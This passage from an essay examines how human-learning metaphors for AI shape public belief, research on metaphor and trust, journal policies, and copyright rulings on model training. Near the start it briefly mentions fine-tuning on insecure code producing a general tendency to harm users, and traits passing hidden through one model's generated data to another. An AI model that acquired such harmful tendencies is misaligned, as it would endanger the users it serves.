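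The comparison with human learning even helps explain inoculation prompting. A child who bluffs in a card game doesn't usually become a liar, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game.

The comparison fails because a pupil who sees a faulty example can ask whether the fault is deliberate, while a network in training can't. The developers' purpose affects the network only if it changes the examples, their context or the reward. Someone who thinks of training as teaching may therefore check only whether they like each answer. They would then miss the difference between the two sets of insecure code, which was in the requests.

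The analogy with human teaching also wouldn't warn a developer about the owls, because no human teacher passes on a love of owls through lists of numbers. It is more useful to ask what changes to this particular network would make this output more probable in this context. For insecure code, a developer who asks this would consider a general tendency to harm users, and for the lists of numbers, the model that wrote them. Reading the text isn't enough, so a developer who fine-tunes one model on another's output should also check how the other model behaves and whether the two share a starting point.

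## What the words do to readers and courts

A developer who thinks of training as teaching can find where the comparison fails by testing the model. Most people have no such check on the words they meet in news reports and in chatbots themselves, such as "learn" and "hallucinate", so a misleading word might leave them with a false belief for years. Critics of borrowed vocabulary since McDermott have generally assumed that this happens. Surveys find many false beliefs about chatbots, but showing that the words caused them is much harder.

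### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses the full data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text to answer questions, but far fewer chose the right explanation of how they do this.

| Question | Answer the post counts as correct | Other answers |
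|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (39%) | Programmers wrote rules (33%); people typed in answers to millions of questions (23%) |
| What does it do when someone asks a question? | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (28%) | It looks up the exact answer in a database (45%); it follows a script of prewritten responses (21%); a person writes the answer (6%) |
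| What does "hallucination" mean? | It makes things up (51%) | It creates images in its mind (21%); too many questions overwhelm it (18%) |

Random guessing would have given each of the four answers to the second question about 25% of responses. The poll's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 28% who chose next-word guessing is barely distinguishable from chance. Random guessing can't explain the 45% who chose the database. Regular chatbot users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing next-word guessing.

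The database answer is understandable, because many chatbots can search the web before they answer, and a user who sees a list of links has good reason to think that the software looked something up. But the network does not produce all its answers this way, and its answers do not exist in finished form beforehand. People who believe otherwise may well trust an invented answer too much.

The answers counted as correct also describe AI in human terms. One says that AI "read" its training text, and the other that it guesses from "patterns it learned". Someone could choose both without knowing that training adjusts weights, while someone who objects to saying that programs read would have had no correct answer to choose. The poll therefore measures how many people recognise the usual comparison, which isn't quite the same as how many understand the process.

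Most of the popular wrong answers describe a chatbot as too much like an old-fashioned computer program, with rules, scripts and stored answers, so human-sounding words probably didn't cause those beliefs. "Hallucination" is more likely to have misled people, because a fifth of them took it to mean that the AI has images in its mind. But the pollsters put that answer on the list and didn't ask a second group about "invented answers" for comparison, so nobody can tell how many people believed it before they saw the question.

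### Metaphors and trust

A multiple-choice question can suggest ideas that people don't otherwise have. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, avoided this by asking people to complete the sentence "AI is like" in their own words and explain why. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, which gave them 11,790 usable answers. A program grouped similar answers, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 common metaphors. These are some of them:

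| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | Rising |
| Robot | 8% | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | Falling |
| Child | 4% | Rising |
| Teacher | 3% | Rising |
| Friend | 2% | Rising |
| God | 1% | Rising |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

To measure how human-like a metaphor is, Cheng and colleagues hid the word "AI" in each answer and had a language model predict which pronoun would fill the gap. The score is

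A = log [(p(he) + p(she)) / p(it)]

Suppose the model fills the blank in "___ is a teacher" with "he" at a probability of 0.3, "she" at 0.2 and "it" at 0.1. The combined probability of "he" and "she" is 5 times that of "it", so the score is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. By this measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The metaphors also became warmer, meaning closer to words such as "friendly" and "kind", while the competence they implied fell by 8%.

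The pronoun score measures what kind of noun people chose, not necessarily what they believe. Someone who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it explains things well. One participant compared it to an uncle who is right half the time, which counts as human-like even though it also describes AI as unreliable.

People's metaphors for AI were related to how much they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and the use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. Warmth and competence mattered about as much as how often a person used AI, and human-likeness mattered less. People who called AI a thief trusted it much less than others did, although "thief" compares AI to a person just as "friend" does.

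These results can't show that metaphors produce trust. Someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend, and a person who has just written something kind about AI may give kind answers in the rest of the survey. Cheng and colleagues themselves warn against causal conclusions, but they still suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god", and that designers should choose metaphors carefully because they may affect how people behave. That advice may be sensible, but it needs an experiment to support it.

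Psychologists have run such experiments on other subjects. The best-known evidence that metaphors change opinions comes from a 2011 experiment in which Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about crime in an invented city. The report described crime as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it, and those who read about a beast were more likely to favour tougher policing. The result is disputed, because Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) found no effect when they repeated the experiment and added a version without a metaphor.

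### The same article with and without human-sounding words

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report an experiment using extracts from published articles, three about large language models and three about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix. They edited each set into two versions with the same content, one with anthropomorphic language and one without. In the anthropomorphic version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the plain version, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

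Each participant read one version, seven or eight pages long, and answered questions about AI before and after. The researchers gave a separate group articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, to check that a single reading could change people's views at all. They collected 900 responses from Americans between January and May 2026 and excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. That left 815 readers, 97 of whom had read the articles about dangers.

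The questions covered 13 measures of opinion. People ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, how well testing can make it safe, and whether its effect on society is good or bad.

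To analyse the answers, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are under two hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as they are if it makes a difference of the size the researchers considered plausible. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should give "no effect" a probability of 5/6, or about 83%.

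| Comparison | Measures that favour an effect | Measures that favour no effect | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sounding against plain, all texts | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Human-sounding against plain, language models only | 1 (weakly) | 7 | 5 |
| Human-sounding against plain, recommendation systems only | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Before against after reading about dangers | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The wording made no substantial difference to readers' opinions, even about responsibility, where critics have particular reason to expect an effect. The plain text about recommendation systems said that companies use them to influence what people buy, while the other version said that the systems themselves influence what people buy. Readers of the two versions changed their views of the developers' and the AI's responsibility by about the same amount.

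Reading the text about dangers clearly made people view AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor 147,324) and feel less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). The second result is less secure because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the text, and one set may have been easier to agree with. The comparison between wordings doesn't have this problem, since both groups got the same questions in the same order.

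This check also limits what the main result can show. An alarming text about AI clearly moved only two of the 13 measures, so the others may be hard to move in one sitting by any means. Even the measure of whether humans might lose control gave an unclear result, although the text was about severe risks to society. Replacing "think" with "mechanisms" is unlikely to have a larger effect.

Before and after reading, participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-sounding expressions in their descriptions. For the articles about language models, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions by a factor of about 18. Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that people used more such expressions after reading about the dangers. But the Bayes factor they print for this is 2.671, lower than the 2.893 they call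 weak evidence in the next comparison, so either the label or the number is probably wrong.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, with or without anthropomorphic wording, and found no overall difference in how much people trusted the products. The effect seemed to depend on the product and the type of wording.

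These are good reasons to doubt that one article full of human-sounding verbs changes what people think of AI, but they don't show what happens when someone reads such articles for years. Hou and colleagues also point out that an effect too small for them to detect could still matter across millions of readers. They didn't ask what readers believed about mechanism, such as whether a chatbot looks up its answers or keeps copies of its training text. A reader could come to believe either without changing their views on doctors, job losses or safety testing. The plain version also kept some borrowed words, including "learning" in "deep learning models", so the experiment didn't test "learning" by itself.

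Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply. They could tell one group that a model "memorised" some of its training text and another that its weights "store information about" some of that text, then ask both groups the Searchlight question about databases.

### A metaphor for the chatbot someone is using

Metaphors have a clearer effect when they describe a particular chatbot that people are about to use. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had 260 people work with what they thought was an AI system, which a metaphor compared to, for example, a toddler or an experienced butler. A person actually typed the replies, without knowing which metaphor the user had seen.

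Users rated the system more highly when the metaphor suggested low competence, although the replies were equally good. In a second study, people's intention to keep using the system fell quickly as the competence suggested by the metaphor rose. But in a third, people who had not yet tried the system were more attracted by metaphors that suggested high competence and warmth. Metaphors probably affect ratings by setting expectations. People expect a butler to understand a request, so they are disappointed when he doesn't, but they are impressed when a toddler does.

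In a similar experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and more empathetic than the others, even though the software was the same.

These results are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues. Khadpe and colleagues varied how much ability people expected, rather than whether the description sounded human, since a toddler and a butler are both human. Their participants also judged one system right after using it, while Hou's readers gave opinions about AI in general that they had probably held for some time. A description seems to matter most when people know little else about the thing it describes.

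### Six misconceptions and the policies of journals

Polls and experiments treat each belief separately. Lin instead tries to explain where false beliefs about language models come from. On this account, a folk theory starts from something true and goes wrong by ignoring one of four distinctions:

- what the network trained to do, as against what the finished product can do
- the probabilities a model has learned, as against the particular text that software picks from them
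- information in the weights, in the context and in external stores
- doing a task well, as against having beliefs and intentions of one's own

The slogan that a chatbot gives "the average of the internet" is wrong because it ignores the second distinction. In the pet shop example, the trained model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. If the software always picks the more probable word instead of choosing randomly according to these probabilities, the output is "cat" every time. Bland text can therefore come from a setting that a company chose, even when the model has learned plenty of unusual possibilities.

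Lin then looks for the same mistakes in the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS), and the American Psychological Association (APA).

| Folk theory | What is true in it | Policy statement that Lin connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Pretraining does consist of predicting tokens | Output can be plausible as language but not as science (APS) |
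| It is the average of the internet | The model learns which continuations are probable | Training may stop at a certain date and leave gaps (SAGE, APS) |
| It just memorises | Models do reproduce some texts | Output may include long passages from other sources (SAGE, APS) |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, but products may save conversations | The provider will probably have access to what users enter (APA) |
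| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | None |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks without a human-like mind | It can't replicate human creative and critical thinking (SAGE, APS) |

The statement about creative and critical thinking is the clearest error in the table. It makes a sweeping claim about what models can't do, when a journal only needs to know whether the author has checked the work. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have also made the claim hard to defend. Some of Lin's other examples are less convincing. A chatbot's output can sound right and be scientifically wrong, as APS says, and APS doesn't blame this on next-token prediction. The APA's warning doesn't mention weights, context or logs, but it is good advice for anyone about to paste a confidential manuscript into a chatbot.

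Lin argues that a policy should address the system someone actually used. Two trials of medical diagnosis show differences that a general statement about what "AI" can do would miss. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it, a difference that could have been due to chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than that second group. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model each made a separate assessment before the model combined the two. Doctors working this way scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

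Lin cites a study in which about 70% of journals had a policy on AI, but authors rarely disclosed using it, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without. If the policies had no detectable effect, a mistaken phrase in one of them probably had none either.

Words can matter more in a legal dispute, where one side may try to base an argument on them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

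### Two judges and the human reader

In law, the comparison with human learning has mattered most in copyright. American law allows some copying without permission, called fair use, and judges decide what qualifies by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use with a new purpose is called transformative, which counts in its favour. In June 2025, two judges of the same California court, ruling two days apart, applied this test to the training of language models.

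Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first ruling, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Three authors had sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books. According to the ruling, the authors themselves made the comparison with a human reader, arguing that using books to train Claude was like using books to train a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to prevent that use.

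Alsup turned the authors' argument against them. He reasoned that authors can charge for a copy of a book, but not for each time a reader rereads it, remembers it or draws on it to write something new. If training a model is like training a person, he concluded, it must be allowed too. The authors also argued that computers shouldn't be free to do what people do, and cited a ruling against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Alsup answered that the tool didn't generate new text and competed directly with the original product.

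For the purpose of the ruling, Alsup accepted the authors' claim that the models had memorised their works almost word for word, in compressed form. This weakens the comparison with human learning, because American law can treat a file on a company's computer as a copy, but not a memory in a reader's head. But Alsup held that any copies inside the model served the same transformative purpose as the training. He also relied heavily on the filters between the model and the public, and on the fact that the authors didn't accuse Claude of giving users any infringing text. He wrote that such outputs would have made it a different case.

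The comparison mattered most in the analysis of the fourth factor, the effect on the market. The authors predicted that models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed they were right but dismissed the point as no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition.

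Anthropic lost the part of the case about keeping pirated books, which had nothing to do with how models learn. The company had downloaded more than seven million of them and kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to use for training. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

Judge Vince Chhabria issued the second ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in a case thirteen authors brought over the training of Llama. He rejected the comparison with human learning twice, once in Meta's favor and once against the company.

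Law professors who supported the authors had argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one. In their view, Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose, so the use wasn't transformative. Chhabria replied that a model predicts a missing word, adjusts itself according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. "This is not how a human reads a book", he wrote. He added that giving a book to one student is unlike building a tool that anyone can use to write. Both points helped Meta, and he found its use highly transformative.

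On the fourth factor, he called Alsup's schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". Unlike a schoolchild, one person with a language model can produce countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take. This objection doesn't depend on how networks learn. A machine that learned exactly as a child does, but could write a million novels a year, would have the same effect on the market.

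Meta had also described training in technical rather than human terms, arguing that Llama took only statistical information from the books, such as word order and word frequencies, and made no use of their creative expression. Chhabria rejected this argument too. Writers express themselves through word choice and word order, so in his view statistics about them come from the expression that copyright protects.

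Even so, Meta won. Chhabria thought that a flood of competing books could defeat fair use in many cases, but these authors had presented no evidence that Llama was reducing their sales. They had also argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks in a row from any of them. Cooper and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.1 70B had stored hardly any of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The evidence might have been very different if J.K. Rowling had sued over *Harry Potter*.

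The two rulings give a rough indication of how much the comparison with human learning mattered. Both judges found the training transformative, but only Alsup relied on the comparison with a human reader, so that finding didn't require it. They disagreed about competing books, where Alsup relied on little besides the comparison with schoolchildren. The outcome was the same for both companies because the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not documented lost sales. If they had, the judges' disagreement over whether training a model is like teaching schoolchildren could have decided the case.

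The ruling in *Kadrey* also uses "memory" in two senses. Chhabria wrote that books are good for training a model's "memory", and explained that the technical term for how much it can hold there is the context window. A few pages later, he described Meta's efforts to stop its models "memorizing" copyrighted text, which concerns the weights rather than the context window. The ambiguity did no harm in this case because the result depended on what Llama could output, but it could in a case about what the weights contain.

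### What others made of the comparison

In a May 2025 report on generative AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning. It pointed out that the law doesn't excuse everything people do in order to learn. A student can't, for example, copy every book in a library to study from. The Office also argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while AI training involves perfect copies and leads to a model that can produce work at superhuman speed and scale.

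The point about the student is the strongest, because it shows that even if training is like learning, the companies would still need more than that likeness. The contrast between imperfect impressions and perfect copies holds only in part. The training dataset contains perfect copies, but the weights keep only scattered traces of most books and keep a few almost whole. The Office considered the weights separately and said that whether they count as a copy depends on how much protected text the model has retained. Its report doesn't bind the courts, and neither judge adopted its reasoning in full.

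After the rulings, people used the comparison to summarise them. In its guide to fair use decisions, the U.S. Copyright Office explains the finding on training in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* with the image of a reader who memorises many books to become a writer. Its page on *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* focuses on competing books, and says that Chhabria found harm from them potentially relevant but insufficiently pleaded.

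The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed Chhabria's rejection of what it called a flawed comparison, and said Alsup was wrong to accept it. The Guild describes the comparison as an argument that AI companies often make, but people on the authors' side used it too in both cases, hoping to make training look like an ordinary use of a book. Comparing training to reading can support either side because it doesn't settle whether the law should treat training as permitted learning or as the ordinary use that authors are paid for.

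### Does a model contain copies?

In November 2025, two European courts gave answers that seem to conflict on a narrower question. On 4 November the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

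The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. Getty didn't claim that the weights stored its photographs. It argued that they were an infringing copy because making the model would have infringed copyright in Britain. The ruling therefore depended on the meaning of "infringing copy" in the statute and on an undisputed fact about the weights. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

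The claim that image generators never store pictures would be too strong as a general statement. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to extract 350,000 of the most frequently repeated images in the training data of an early version of Stable Diffusion, and obtained about a hundred near-identical copies. That is a tiny share, and it does not show whether the model stored any of Getty's photographs.

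A week later the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The case concerned nine well-known songs, whose lyrics OpenAI's models had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from their training data as a whole. The court held that the lyrics were in the weights, because the models could reproduce them, and that it didn't matter that they took the form of numbers expressing probabilities. This ruling was also open to appeal.

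The two courts therefore had different evidence as well as different laws. The Munich judges had nine named texts and the corresponding outputs, while the London judge had a model that both sides agreed stored none of the photographs at issue. Neither court relied on a comparison with a human reader.

The Munich case depended partly on two of the everyday words for training, because they appear in the statute. European law lets companies copy works they have lawful access to for "text and data mining", unless the owner has objected. It defines this as automated analysis that produces information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". OpenAI relied on that exception. The court accepted that it can cover copies made to analyse text, but held that it doesn't cover song lyrics that remain in the model afterwards, since a complete lyric is more than information about patterns. On this reasoning,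 a single training run can be lawful for the thousands of texts that left only general regularities in the weights and unlawful for the few that the model can recite.
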